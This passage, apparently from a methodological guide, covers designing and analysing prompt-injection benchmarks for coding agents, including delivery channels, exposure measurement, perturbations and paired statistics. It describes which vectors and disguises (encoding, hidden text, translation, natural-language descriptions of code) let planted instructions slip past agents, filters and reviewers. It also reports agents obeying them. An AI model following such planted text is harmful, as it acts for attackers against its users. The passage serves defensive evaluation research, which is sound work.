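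Pooling the benchmarks covers most individual categories, but an agent might resist a hidden attack and a conditional attack and still fall for one that is both. Nine two-way dimensions allow $2^9 = 512$ complete descriptions of an attack, which is too many to cover easily. Chang and colleagues therefore checked pairs:

$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 36 \times 4 = 144$$

Nineteen of these 144 combinations (13%) were missing from all nine benchmarks. Fifteen of the 19 paired the less common category of one dimension with the less common category of another. There are 36 such combinations, one for each pair of dimensions, so 42% of them were untested. Only four of the other 108 combinations were missing.

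The 13% figure could be too high or too low. A combination counts as covered if it occurs in even one benchmark, and testing every pair of properties would still leave most combinations of three or more untested. But AgentDojo and IPIArena, a collection of attacks from a public competition, have no information on whether their sources are trusted, so some gaps may come from missing information. The labels also involve judgement. For example, Chang and colleagues count booking a flight and booking a hotel as different topics, and a broader definition would make more attacks on-topic.

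They then checked whether such gaps can change a result. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office workspace and made a variant of each with a specified combination of properties. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent low-cost OpenAI model, the attacks failed in all 40 originals but succeeded in seven of the variants (17.5%). For the older GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from zero to 45%. These results show that a model with a perfect score on a familiar benchmark can still fail on similar cases. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one property, because the variants sometimes also differed from the originals in the user's task or the attacker's goal.

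### Counting cases and counting attacks

A test suite can have many cases but narrow coverage. LLMail-Inject, another of the nine benchmarks, has 208,095 unique attack samples but only four scenarios, which determine the attacker's goal. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) likewise criticises benchmarks that replay the same payload across runs.

SWEADV applies five attack types to the same 150 issues, for a total of 750 cases. This is a narrow range of attacks, but reusing the issues shows how much the outcome depends on the issue and ensures that differences between attack types don't come from one type having easier issues. Suite designers should report the number of distinct harmful actions, tasks and delivery vectors, as well as the total number of cases.

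An experiment may also test fewer kinds of attack than its benchmark contains. Nguyen and colleagues report that adding explicit warnings about injection to the agent's instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. They measured this on 20 of INFUSE's 56 attacks, none of which involved data theft. The result is encouraging for the other four categories but does not show how well such warnings prevent data theft.

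### Comparing categories fairly

The low success rate of IssueTrojanBench's resource-exhaustion attacks doesn't prove that agents are well protected against that harm. A less conspicuous request with the same effect might succeed much more often.

Chen and colleagues found that agents were fairly resistant to producing sexual content or helping with weapons, and more vulnerable to data theft and privilege escalation, where the harm depends on context. They suggest that the models' safety training may be responsible. This pattern, too, may reflect how alarming a request looks, but the evidence is only suggestive because the categories differ in other ways. Nguyen and colleagues offer related evidence from GPT-5, which often treated planted instructions as legitimate prerequisites and carried them out along with the user's task. In such cases, an attack's success may depend more on how well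 the request fits the task than on the harm it would do.

If a test suite assigns each attack category its own severity tier, its results can't separate the effect of category from the effect of severity. CodeIPI may have this problem. It has 15 payloads for data theft, 10 for code execution and 10 for persistence, and its three severity tiers also have 15, 10 and 10 payloads, which suggests that each tier corresponds to one category.

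The position paper by Siu and colleagues proposes keeping the action constant and changing the task. An agent might receive the same request to install a package while making a repair that plausibly needs one and while fixing a spelling mistake. A builder can also write a mild and an alarming version of the payload in every category, and use the same tasks for all of them. If agents still resist one category more than another when the payloads are equally mild, the harm itself becomes a more likely explanation.

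## Choosing the delivery vectors

After choosing the harms, the builder decides how each payload will reach the agent. The delivery vector determines which attackers the suite represents, since a stranger can post an issue but can't normally edit a project's test files. It also affects the score, which is easy to misread because an agent can pass a test by never reading the payload.

### Who can write to each channel

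Published suites for coding agents mostly use the following channels.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When an agent reads it | A suite that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or comment | Anyone with an account, if the project is public | At the start of a repair, though it may have to fetch the comments | *IssueTrojanBench* |
| README file | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they accept | While it installs or explores the project | CodeIPI |
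| Source code comment | As for the README | When it opens that file | CodeIPI |
| Test file | As for the README | When it inspects the tests, though it can also run them unread | *Beyond the Payload* |
| Rule file | As for the README | Usually at the start of a session | *RepoGuardBench* |
| Tool description | The tool's publisher | Usually at the start of a session, even if it never uses the tool | DTap |
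| Web page | The site's owner, and often commenters | When it follows a link or searches | *IssueTrojanBench* |
| Document, such as a PDF | Whoever shares it | When it opens the document | *IssueTrojanBench* |
| Image alt-text | The author of the page or issue | When the harness passes it on with the page | *IssueTrojanBench* |

An attacker who can't get a change accepted may still reach a project's files by taking over a contributor's account or publishing a malicious project of their own. They can also exploit pipelines that run an agent automatically on pull requests.

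An agent may encounter a payload in a different place from where the attacker planted it. For instance, a payload in a file name can reach the agent through a directory listing in the terminal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore record both places in INFUSE, which plants payloads in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and labels everything the agent reads as one of 12 types. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an attacker can also plant a rule file long before an agent reads it.

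*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Gray Swan required any place where an attack was planted to be reasonably accessible to any malicious outsider and to have room for text of any length. The length requirement gives the attacker more freedom but excludes channels that only hold short text, such as file names.

### Resistance and missed payloads

Suppose an attack in a README file succeeds in 10% of runs. The agent may have read the file every time and resisted nine times out of ten. Or it may have opened the file in only a fifth of the runs and obeyed half the time. In the second case the agent is quite vulnerable, and a task that requires the README would expose this. For a written instruction, the two parts multiply:

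$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{exposed})$$

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) measured how often injected text reached an agent and how often the agent followed it. Their suite, BackDrop, gives assistants everyday tasks in apps such as email and payments, with several hazards planted among the records. On average across 16 models, the injected text reached the agent in 56.0% of runs. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read it.

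Differences in exposure can also distort comparisons. BackDrop includes messages in which one of the user's contacts asks the agent to change the task without the authority to do so. Agents followed these messages in 37.1% of all runs, 3.6 times as often as injected text. But they also read the messages more often than injected text, in 77.4% of runs. Counting only runs in which agents read the attack, they followed the messages 46.2% of the time, 2.4 times the rate for injected text.

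A fault in the harness can prevent the agent from being exposed to the attack. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that planted a payload only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases. As a result, 39 of its 43 payloads never arrived, but the benchmark still counted each as an attack. Missing payloads would normally make agents look secure, but the benchmark also counted legitimate uses of the attacker's chosen tool as successful attacks. It reported an ASR of 62.8% for one open model. In Shaw's corrected version, that model obeyed none of the planted text, and this result is evidence about its resistance because it reached the text in 41 of 43 attacks.

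Runs that end early cause a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models in INFUSE, at 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting the result as evidence of robustness.

The point at which an agent encounters a payload may matter too. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) delivered payloads at five different points in 20 scenarios. Its published odds correspond to 12 successes at the first point, four at the second, two at the third and none after that. Agents may pay less attention to instructions that arrive late. Some of the decline could also occur because an agent that finishes its task in two steps never reads a payload planted at the third.

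### Recording exposure

The best evidence that the model saw a payload is the text the harness sent to it. A tester can search each prompt for the payload or for a unique marker beside it. A log entry showing that the agent opened a file is weaker evidence, because the harness may pass on only part of a long file. *OctoBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow instructions from several sources, uses recorded sessions to work out what the model saw. If a commercial product hides its prompts, file and network logs may be the only substitute.

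Shaw's harness prevents some failures by rejecting a suite before the first run if a payload's location doesn't exist or if the user's task never requires the agent to read that location.

The scoring should then keep exposed runs separate, meaning those in which the planted content reached the model but the attack made no measurable progress. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) does this for 14,560 runs. One of its two judges classed 5.6% as full successes, 2.0% as partial successes, 68.4% as explicit refusals and 21.6% as exposed. The exposed runs are worth reading by hand, since the agent could have done anything from quietly resisting the attack to trying to carry it out and failing.

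A tester can also ensure that the agent sees the planted text, as InjecAgent did. Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions, each from the point where the planted text appeared. *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a model may behave oddly when it takes over a session that another model began. Lia and Dipta intervened less. In 195 of their 206 scenarios, they added a sentence to the user's request telling the agent to read the user's messages. They used the same sentence in the versions with no hazard.

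Suites should report the success rate both over all runs and over exposed runs. The overall rate is closer to the risk an operator faces on those tasks, while the rate among exposed runs better measures resistance. Testers should still be careful when using the second rate to compare agents. In BackDrop, more capable models tended to read more of the planted text, so the exposed runs of a strong model and a weak one may cover different tasks.

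### Keeping the payload the same

If a README contains a mild request and an issue contains an alarming one, a difference in attack success may come from the requests rather than the channels. A fair comparison uses the same harmful action, the same justification and, as far as the channel allows, the same words. *IssueTrojanBench* comes close to this, so the gap between five vectors at 72.2% and alt-text at 16.7% is fairly easy to interpret.

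*AgentBouncer* (2026), a study of a defence for coding agents, delivers each of 85 attack goals through four vectors, for 340 attacks. The cover story also changes with the vector. One vector presents the harmful action as an essential setup step, while another puts it behind a tool described as useful, such as a syntax checker. A difference in results between these vectors could therefore come from the cover story rather than the vector itself.

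*LivePI* (2026) adapts its payloads to the format of each channel, which is hard to avoid. But one channel, a malicious code package, uses code that runs by itself instead of an instruction to the agent, and it covers only four of the five attack goals. For these reasons, its score is not comparable with the other channels' scores.

Testing each vector with only one payload is also not enough. In BackDrop, models lost 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when injected text came in an email, and 24.3% when it came in a text message. For requests from the user's contacts, the losses were almost equal, at 46.8% by email and 46.0% by text message. If the tasks behind these figures are comparable, the choice of channel can matter a great deal for one kind of payload and hardly at all for another.

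### CIPR and the effect of the user's task

*Beyond the Payload*, by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026), introduces CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). The paper examines how the user's choices affect an attack already in the project. The attacker can change any file but doesn't know what the user will ask for.

The suite uses 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. It varies three things:

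- the task: install and run the project, run its tests, fix a real bug or add a requested feature
- the prompt style: a neutral baseline, a chatty and vague request, a terse and incomplete one, or a vague one full of typing errors
- the extra instructions: none, ordinary skills, or skills plus security rules

These make $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$ combinations. Each was tested on all 20 projects with two payload layouts, one with the harmful code in the target file and one with it in a separate script that the file called. This gives 1,920 cases, each run once. All runs used Codex with GPT-5.4, with permission to do anything without approval.

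The payload sent a file to a stand-in server, and a run counted as a success if the server received the secret. GPT-4o judged from the session record whether the agent had warned the user. On 192 records that people also labelled, GPT-4o and the human labellers each counted 20 warnings but disagreed on six records.

| Task | File with the payload | ASR | Alert rate | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
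| Run tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% |
| Prepare environment | Configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% |
| Add feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% |
| Fix bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as up to a 4.5-fold difference between tasks, but their percentages give a ratio of about 5.3 (45.5% to 8.6%), or about 3.1 against feature requests.

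The contrast between running tests and preparing the environment has a more serious problem because the file changes along with the task. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent audits a configuration file but treats test files as code to run. This is plausible, and they give a matched example from one project, but harmful code may also look stranger in a configuration file than in a test file. To separate the two explanations, a suite would have to plant the payload in both files for both tasks. The other three tasks all use the test file, so differences among them are easier to attribute to the task.

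### What exposure means when the payload is code

CIPR also reports how often the agent read the poisoned file in the runs without skills. It gives rates for environment preparation, for running tests and for each prompt style. The other counts below are calculated by subtraction.

| Task | Agent read the file | ASR if read | ASR if not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare environment | 140 of 162 (86.4%) | 37 of 140 (26.4%) | 11 of 22 (50.0%) |
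| Run tests | 115 of 159 (72.3%) | 59 of 115 (51.3%) | 12 of 44 (27.3%) |
| Fix bug or add feature | 281 of 320 (87.8%) | 26 of 281 (9.3%) | 0 of 39 |

Some attacks succeeded even though the agent never read the file, because CIPR's payload is code, and an install or test command can run it without the code entering the model's context. The multiplication rule for written instructions therefore doesn't apply. A suite with executable payloads needs to record whether the code ran as well as whether the agent read it.

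The table also helps explain the low scores for repairs. The agent read the poisoned file in almost 88% of those runs, so failing to open the file can't be the main reason. More likely, it read the test file but didn't run the part that held the payload. This fits Zhu and colleagues' view that repairs involve more selective inspection of the code.

CIPR thus largely measures whether an agent checks untrusted code before running it. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would have lost the same data. This risk is real, but it differs from the risk that an agent obeys a stranger's comment, and an ASR that pooled the two would be hard to act on.

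### Security rules and terse prompts

Security rules raised the alert rate from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate barely changed. It was 22.6% with no extra instructions, 22.3% with security rules and 25.5% with ordinary skills alone, and the three confidence intervals overlap. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the warning often comes after the code has run.

The average hides some variation between tasks. With skills and security rules added, the attack success rate fell from 29.6% to 18.8% for environment preparation but rose from 4.4% to 11.9% for bug fixes. Either change could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks to compare and each case was run once. Still, the flat average is not good evidence that security rules are useless for every task.

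Terse prompts lowered the ASR from 25.8% to 20.5%. After adjustment for task and extra instructions, the odds of a successful attack were 29% lower than with the baseline prompt (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). *Beyond the Payload* explains this in two incompatible ways. Its main results suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and find the poisoned files. In its case study, the agent makes only 37 tool calls instead of 52 and runs two test commands instead of six, so it stops before it reaches the payload.

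The second explanation fits the data better. With terse prompts, agents read poisoned files and raised alerts slightly less often, whereas more thorough exploration should have increased both. They also completed fewer tasks, 54.7% against 62.3%.

Even so, the case study is an odd choice because it comes from an issue-fixing task, and across those tasks the ASR was slightly higher with terse prompts (13.4%) than with the baseline (11.7%). The reduction came from environment preparation, where the ASR fell from 28.7% to 13.3%, and from running tests, where it fell from 51.3% to 41.7%. The ASR may not have fallen for issue fixing because those prompts always included the full issue, so even the terse versions gave the agent plenty of information.

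### CIPR across agents

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without skills on three other configurations, including OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Each cell gives the ASR and then the alert rate.

| Configuration | Prepare environment | Run tests | Fix bug | Add feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6% / 30.9% | 44.7% / 8.2% | 4.4% / 1.2% | 11.9% / 1.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8% / 36.2% | 41.9% / 10.6% | 10.6% / 3.8% | 15.6% / 0.6% |
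| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2% / 21.8% | 13.1% / 2.5% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 5.0% / 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% / 20.1% | 12.2% / 11.5% | 4.6% / 0.7% | 1.9% / 2.5% |

The paper concludes that running tests has the highest attack success rate and the lowest alert rate in every configuration. The claim about alerts is wrong, because repairs had a lower alert rate in every configuration. Running tests did have the highest attack success rate, but outside Codex its lead over environment preparation is small and could be due to chance.

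GPT-5.4 had an overall ASR of 22.6% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, so a model's ASR doesn't always carry over from one harness to another as it did in *IssueTrojanBench*. The ASR may be lower in OpenCode partly because GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks there (20.6%, compared with 36.8% in Codex, according to the paper's inventory of runs).

This problem is worse for Claude Code, which Zhu and colleagues call the most resistant. According to the inventory, it completed none of its 610 tasks in this condition. Either it did very little, and so may seldom have run the poisoned code, or the completion check was faulty. The check is somewhat suspect because the same Codex runs have a completion rate of 36.8% in the inventory and 64.3% in the main results. Without exposure figures for Claude Code, its 6.6% ASR is weak evidence of resistance.

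### Comparing vectors in CodeIPI and DTap

Every task in Inspect Evals' CodeIPI is a bug fix, but the delivery channel varies. Ten of the 35 attacks are in issue text, ten in source comments, ten in README files and five in configuration files. The agent has a command line and a Python tool. In the published runs, its instructions included a warning about injection.

Across Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents fully or partly complied with 9 of 40 attacks in issue text, 9 of 40 in source comments, 2 of 20 in configuration files and 1 of 40 in README files. (The count for issue text treats as resisted an attack that Sonnet 4.6 flagged. The model's overall score does the same, but one of the published tables doesn't.) Sonnet 4 accounts for 11 of the 21 failures, all 11 in issue text and source comments.

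Inspect Evals attributes the pattern to closeness to the task, since an agent has to read the issue and the code carefully to do its job. But CodeIPI doesn't record whether the agent saw the injected text. The agent always receives the issue text, while it can often fix a bug without opening the README. The near-perfect resistance to README attacks may therefore include many runs in which the agent never saw the attack.

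Each channel was also tested with so few attacks that a single one moves a model's score by ten percentage points in most channels and by 20 for configuration files. The results may miss some data thefts, because they date from April 9, 2026, five days before the data-theft check was corrected to look for the planted secrets in messages returned by tools.

DTap, from May 2026, covers a wider range of channels. Chen and colleagues divide them into the user's prompt, tool descriptions, skills and the environment, which includes emails, web pages and files. An attacking agent chose the wording and location of each payload. It had up to ten attempts against a substitute target, such as an agent built on GPT-5.1, and could switch to another channel if the payload hadn't reached the target. Chen and colleagues then ran the successful attacks, unchanged, on the agents under test.

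In the 1,998 tasks with a third-party attacker, attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25.2% of the time overall and 56.0% of the time on coding tasks. For an agent built with Google's development kit and Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 55.7% and 77.9%. Attacks through skills and tool descriptions succeeded more often than attacks through the environment. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat emails and web pages as external, and place more trust in the text of their own skills and tool descriptions.

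That may be right, but the design can't establish it. The attacking agent tailored each payload to its vector, so the payloads differ as well as the vectors. Tool descriptions also tend to enter the prompt automatically, whereas the target agent has to find an email or a file, so part of the gap could arise because the agent sees tool descriptions more often. The gap also depends on the harness. OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer for its user, resisted attacks through tool descriptions much better than the agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits.

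## Perturbing the wording and presentation

A payload that succeeds in one wording may fail in another. If a suite contains only one version of each payload, nobody can tell whether its score depends on what the attacker asked for or on how the request happened to look. A perturbation changes the wording, position or presentation of a payload and keeps the request the same, which lets a tester separate the two. (CIPR's prompt styles varied the user's request and left the payload alone, so they answer a different question.)

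Researchers tested language software this way before coding agents existed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for finding faults that an average accuracy score conceals. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the output. For instance, a program that classes a passenger's complaint as negative should still do so when one place name is swapped for another. Google's commercial program failed this test in 20.8% of cases. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs relate, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either.

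CheckList also has directional tests, which check that a change to the input does not move the output in a particular direction. For example, adding an insult to a complaint should not make a model rate the complaint as more positive. An agent suite could check that an agent does not become more willing to carry out a request when the text includes a statement that it comes from an outsider.

An agent can be invariant in a security test and still be insecure, because it may carry out the attack in both versions. A suite therefore has to report the attack's success rate for each version as well as the difference between them.

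### Kinds of perturbation

The published perturbations fall into roughly six families. Each could affect some guardrails more than others.

| Family | What changes | Guardrail it might affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the payload stands in the surrounding text | The model, or a reviewer who only skims |
| Language | The human language of the payload | A filter trained mainly on English, or a reviewer who can't read it |
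| Emphasis | Capitals or type size | A human reviewer |
| Visibility | Whether a person's normal view shows the payload | A human reviewer |
| Encoding | Whether a reader must decode the payload | A text filter or a human reviewer |
| Paraphrase | The words that express the request | A filter that looks for known phrases |

The evidence on payload position is mixed. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same payloads at the start, middle or end of the text that carried them. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the payload.

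| Setting | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workplace apps | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| General tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the end is consistently the most effective position for a payload, but in coding its lead over the start is only 0.4 percentage points. The only large position effect comes from the setting with the oldest model, so either the setting or the model could explain it. For coding agents, the choice of file mattered much more than position. GPT-5.4 followed payloads in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often as the same payloads in a code or data file.

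*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports a different ranking of positions within a rule file. Payloads succeeded 82.6% of the time at the beginning, 77.3% at the end and 74.0% in the middle. That comparison used one agent, one model and five software packages. Neither study supports a general rule about position, so a suite that covers position should test all three.

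Paraphrase is the hardest family to limit to changes in wording. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that tailored two prompts to their context by changing at most 20% of each. Successes rose from 7 to 39 for one prompt and from 14 to 35 for the other. The sample was small, and the edits arguably changed more than the wording, because even a small edit can give the agent a new reason to comply that is connected to its task. The same problem arises in CodeIPI, where Inspect Evals has 15 plain payloads and 20 that claim some authority. A claim of authority adds a reason to obey, so the two groups differ in more than style.

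### Recording each guardrail separately

A perturbation can get an attack past a text filter or a human reviewer even if it doesn't change the model's behavior. Suppose a model carries out 40 of 100 payloads in English and the same 40 in translation, but a filter catches 35 of those 40 in English and only 10 in translation. The model's ASR is 40% in both cases, while the share of attacks that get past both the model and the filter rises from 5% to 30%. A tester who measured only the model would report that language makes no difference, while one who measured only the final outcome might blame the model for the filter's weakness.

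Visibility and interpretability are the dimensions of Chang and colleagues' taxonomy that matter most for human review. A review screen that exposes everything the agent receives would reveal a hidden payload, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who can't read the payload's language or encoding. Both depend on the reviewer, so a suite should specify which view the reviewer uses and which languages they know.

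The model may react differently from the filter or the reviewer. For example, Claude ran the encoded command after rejecting the plain version. But a filter may reject text just for looking strange, so encoding doesn't always help an attacker.

Chang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6-Luna several defences against their 40 AgentDojo variants, seven of which had succeeded without any.

| Added defence | How it works | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
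|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa detector | A small model classifies incoming text | 3 of 40 | 40% |
| PromptArmor | A language model removes planted instructions | 3 of 40 | 90% |
| CaMeL | Planning stays separate from untrusted data | 1 of 40 | 27.5% |

The first two defences stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent finished its work more often with one than with the other. A fourth defence, MELON, let through eight attacks, one more than no defence, which could easily be chance. None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against any of these configurations. Some of the variants changed the request, so they aren't strict perturbations, but the experiment shows why a single score for "the agent" isn't enough.

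To measure guardrails separately, a tester can set the filter to log its decisions without blocking anything, so that every payload reaches the model. A further set of runs with every guardrail switched on gives the penetration rate. Different people should review the plain and perturbed versions, since someone who has seen one will recognise the other.

The log should also record whether the agent refused the payload or silently ignored it. In Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, among failed attacks where GPT-5.4 had read the payload, it ignored the payload in 66.8% of cases and refused it in the other 33.2%. A perturbation that made the agent ignore payloads it would otherwise have refused would leave the ASR unchanged, but the user would no longer get a warning.

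### Setting up a fair comparison

The tester first needs a baseline, which is the same payload run without the perturbation. The baseline should succeed sometimes but not always, so that a perturbation can make it either more or less effective. Some payloads chosen because they succeeded in an earlier run will have succeeded by luck, and these will tend to do worse in any second run. Running the baseline again alongside the perturbed versions keeps the tester from mistaking that drop for an effect of the perturbation.

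Running both versions on the same system also matters. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points between servers. A tester who ran the two versions on different servers could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a perturbation.

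Each perturbed version should differ from the baseline in only one way. If a tester translates a payload, puts it in capitals and moves it to the end of the file all at once, the result won't show which change mattered.

The next step is to check that the meaning survived. Someone who hasn't seen the results can read both versions and write down the action requested, its target and the reason given for it. If any of these differ, the pair contains two different attacks. Kaplan had a separate model write six paraphrases of each test question from a checklist, and each paraphrase was reviewed before use. Chang and colleagues ran their variants through an automated labeller and kept those that had the intended properties. Thirty-five of the 40 passed on the first attempt, and the rest within three. This check is weaker here because it confirms that the intended change took place, but not that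 everything else stayed the same.

The agent's model also has to be able to read the perturbed text, which a tester can check by asking it directly what a translated or encoded payload means. The text also has to reach the model, and a payload in a hidden comment won't if the harness strips such comments from the page first.

The same changes should also go into the benign controls. If the attack is a comment in Mandarin, one control should contain a harmless comment in Mandarin. Otherwise a filter that flags all non-English text would look like an excellent attack detector. CodeIPI reports no false alarms on its ten benign tasks, but these contain no planted text and so couldn't expose such a filter. With only ten controls, the true false-alarm rate could also plausibly be as high as a quarter, even with none observed.

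### Analysing the pairs

The analysis should compare each perturbed run with the unperturbed run of the same case. Some cases are much easier to attack than others, and pairing removes much of that variation. Suppose 100 pairs give the following results.

| | Perturbed attack succeeds | Perturbed attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain attack succeeds** | 60 | 10 |
| **Plain attack fails** | 5 | 25 |

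The plain attack succeeds 70% of the time and the perturbed one 65%. The 85 pairs with matching outcomes don't indicate which version works better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 15. If the perturbation had no effect on the success rate, each of those 15 would be equally likely to favour either version. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would then be

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{15}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{15} = \frac{2 \times 4{,}944}{32{,}768} \approx 0.30$$

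This is the exact version of the test, which suits small numbers better than the usual approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious and prefer the mid-*p* variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here mid-*p* is about 0.21.

Neither value shows that the perturbation has no effect. A high *p*-value means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be compatible with a large effect too. With $b = 10$ and $c = 5$ mismatched pairs out of $n = 100$, the standard error of the difference is

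$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{14.75}}{100} \approx 3.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 2.5. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the size a test would detect 80% of the time. Here that is about 11 points, so this experiment would usually miss a real drop of five points.

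To claim that a perturbation makes no practical difference, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester sets in advance the largest change that would not matter, say five points in either direction. The test supports the claim if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. In the example, the interval runs from a fall of 11.3 points to a rise of 1.3, so the test does not support the claim. If the true difference were zero and 15% of pairs still disagreed, the tester would need a little over 500 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

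Some of the 15 mismatches might not be caused by the perturbation, because an agent can behave differently when it gets the same text twice. Kaplan measures this with a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the samples typically differed by about three points. Testers can do the same by running a suite's plain attacks twice. If those runs also disagree on about 15 cases, the mismatches in the main comparison are probably mostly noise.

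Averaging over repeated runs can reduce that noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, results usually vary more between runs than they do with the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, the gap between two models typically had to be 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduced this to eight points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduced it to between two and four.

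McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which ten variants of one issue are not. Kaplan treats all six paraphrases of a question as one unit when calculating uncertainty, and a security suite should do the same with variants of a seed case. By that standard, the null result for perturbations in *IssueTrojanBench* is based on only six issues.

### CIBER and the form of a request

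*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a suite released in February, tests a more drastic change. It presents a harmful task in three forms: a natural-language instruction, a code description that explains in words how the program should work, and a snippet of the code itself. Ba and colleagues ran 25 scenarios, with 30 test cases each, on six models using four attack methods. The methods placed the attack in the user's prompt, a tool's output, a fabricated conversation history or the system prompt. This makes $25 \times 30 \times 6 \times 4 \times 3 = 54{,}000$ runs.

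The last column below is the remainder. In those runs the agent went along with the request, but the harm didn't occur.

| Form | ASR | Rejected | Attempted without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code description | 62.5% | 8.4% | 29.1% |
| Natural-language instruction | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Code snippet | 48.4% | 14.0% | 37.6% |

Ba and colleagues call this "Natural Language Disguise" and argue that describing malicious code in words gets it past defences that look for suspicious syntax. Code descriptions had a 14.1-point advantage over snippets, and ordinary instructions had a 7.2-point advantage. In their abstract, they attribute the 14.1-point advantage to natural language in general.

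The three forms differ in content as well as presentation. In the paper's example, the natural-language instruction asks for a script that lists the files in a folder. The code description asks for the same script and adds three steps, including which library and function to use. When the attack was in the user's prompt, the text introducing it also varied, demanding obedience to written instructions but presenting snippets as code that needed debugging.

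The extra steps may have raised the ASR by helping weaker models write working code, without making any model more willing to do harm. The table partly supports this: rejections account for only 5.6 points of the 14.1-point difference between descriptions and snippets, and failed attempts account for the other 8.5.

*CIBER* offers better evidence that a filter and a model can react differently. Three of the models ran in OpenCodeInterpreter, which checks code for forbidden syntax before running it, and three in OpenInterpreter, which has no such filter. For attacks in the user's prompt, OpenCodeInterpreter rejected about 37.5% of snippets and 14.6% of descriptions. The overall averages imply that OpenInterpreter rejected between 6% and 7% of each. These rates are consistent with the filter responding to the form of the request and the models mostly not doing so. But the two agents ran different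 models, except for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which received only natural-language instructions in OpenCodeInterpreter.

The order of the three forms also varied by model. When attacks were in the user's prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo was most vulnerable to snippets, which succeeded 90.0% of the time, and GPT-5-mini rejected snippets less often than natural-language instructions.

The attacks through tool output come closest to the indirect injection that coding-agent suites test. They succeeded 75.9% of the time as descriptions, 71.7% as instructions and 64.2% as snippets. But in OpenCodeInterpreter, the test replaced code the model had written with the attacker's code, so the model had no chance to refuse. A cleaner experiment would let the model refuse and give all three forms the same steps and introduction. It would also have the user openly request a harmless equivalent in each form, to check that the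 model can do the task.

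## Crossing the factors and deciding how many runs

The size of a test suite is the product of its factors. Suppose a builder settles on four attack categories, six delivery vectors, five perturbations (counting the plain wording as one) and 20 seed cases, and plans to run everything three times:

$$4 \times 6 \times 5 \times 20 \times 3 = 7{,}200$$

That covers one configuration. Six configurations need 43,200 runs, not counting benign controls, which is 3,600 hours of agent time at five minutes a run. A seventh delivery vector would add 7,200 runs. Most builders will have to cut something, and some cuts lose much more information than others.

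### Full and fractional designs

A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors. It can show how much each factor matters on average and whether factors interact, for example whether malicious packages are unusually effective in README files. A fractional design runs a chosen subset of the combinations. It can still estimate the average effects, but it can't separate them from some of the interactions.

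A small example shows how this happens. Two categories, two vectors and two languages make eight combinations, and a tester runs these four:

| Category | Vector | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Issue | Mandarin |
| Malicious package | Issue | English |
| Data theft | README | English |
| Malicious package | README | Mandarin |

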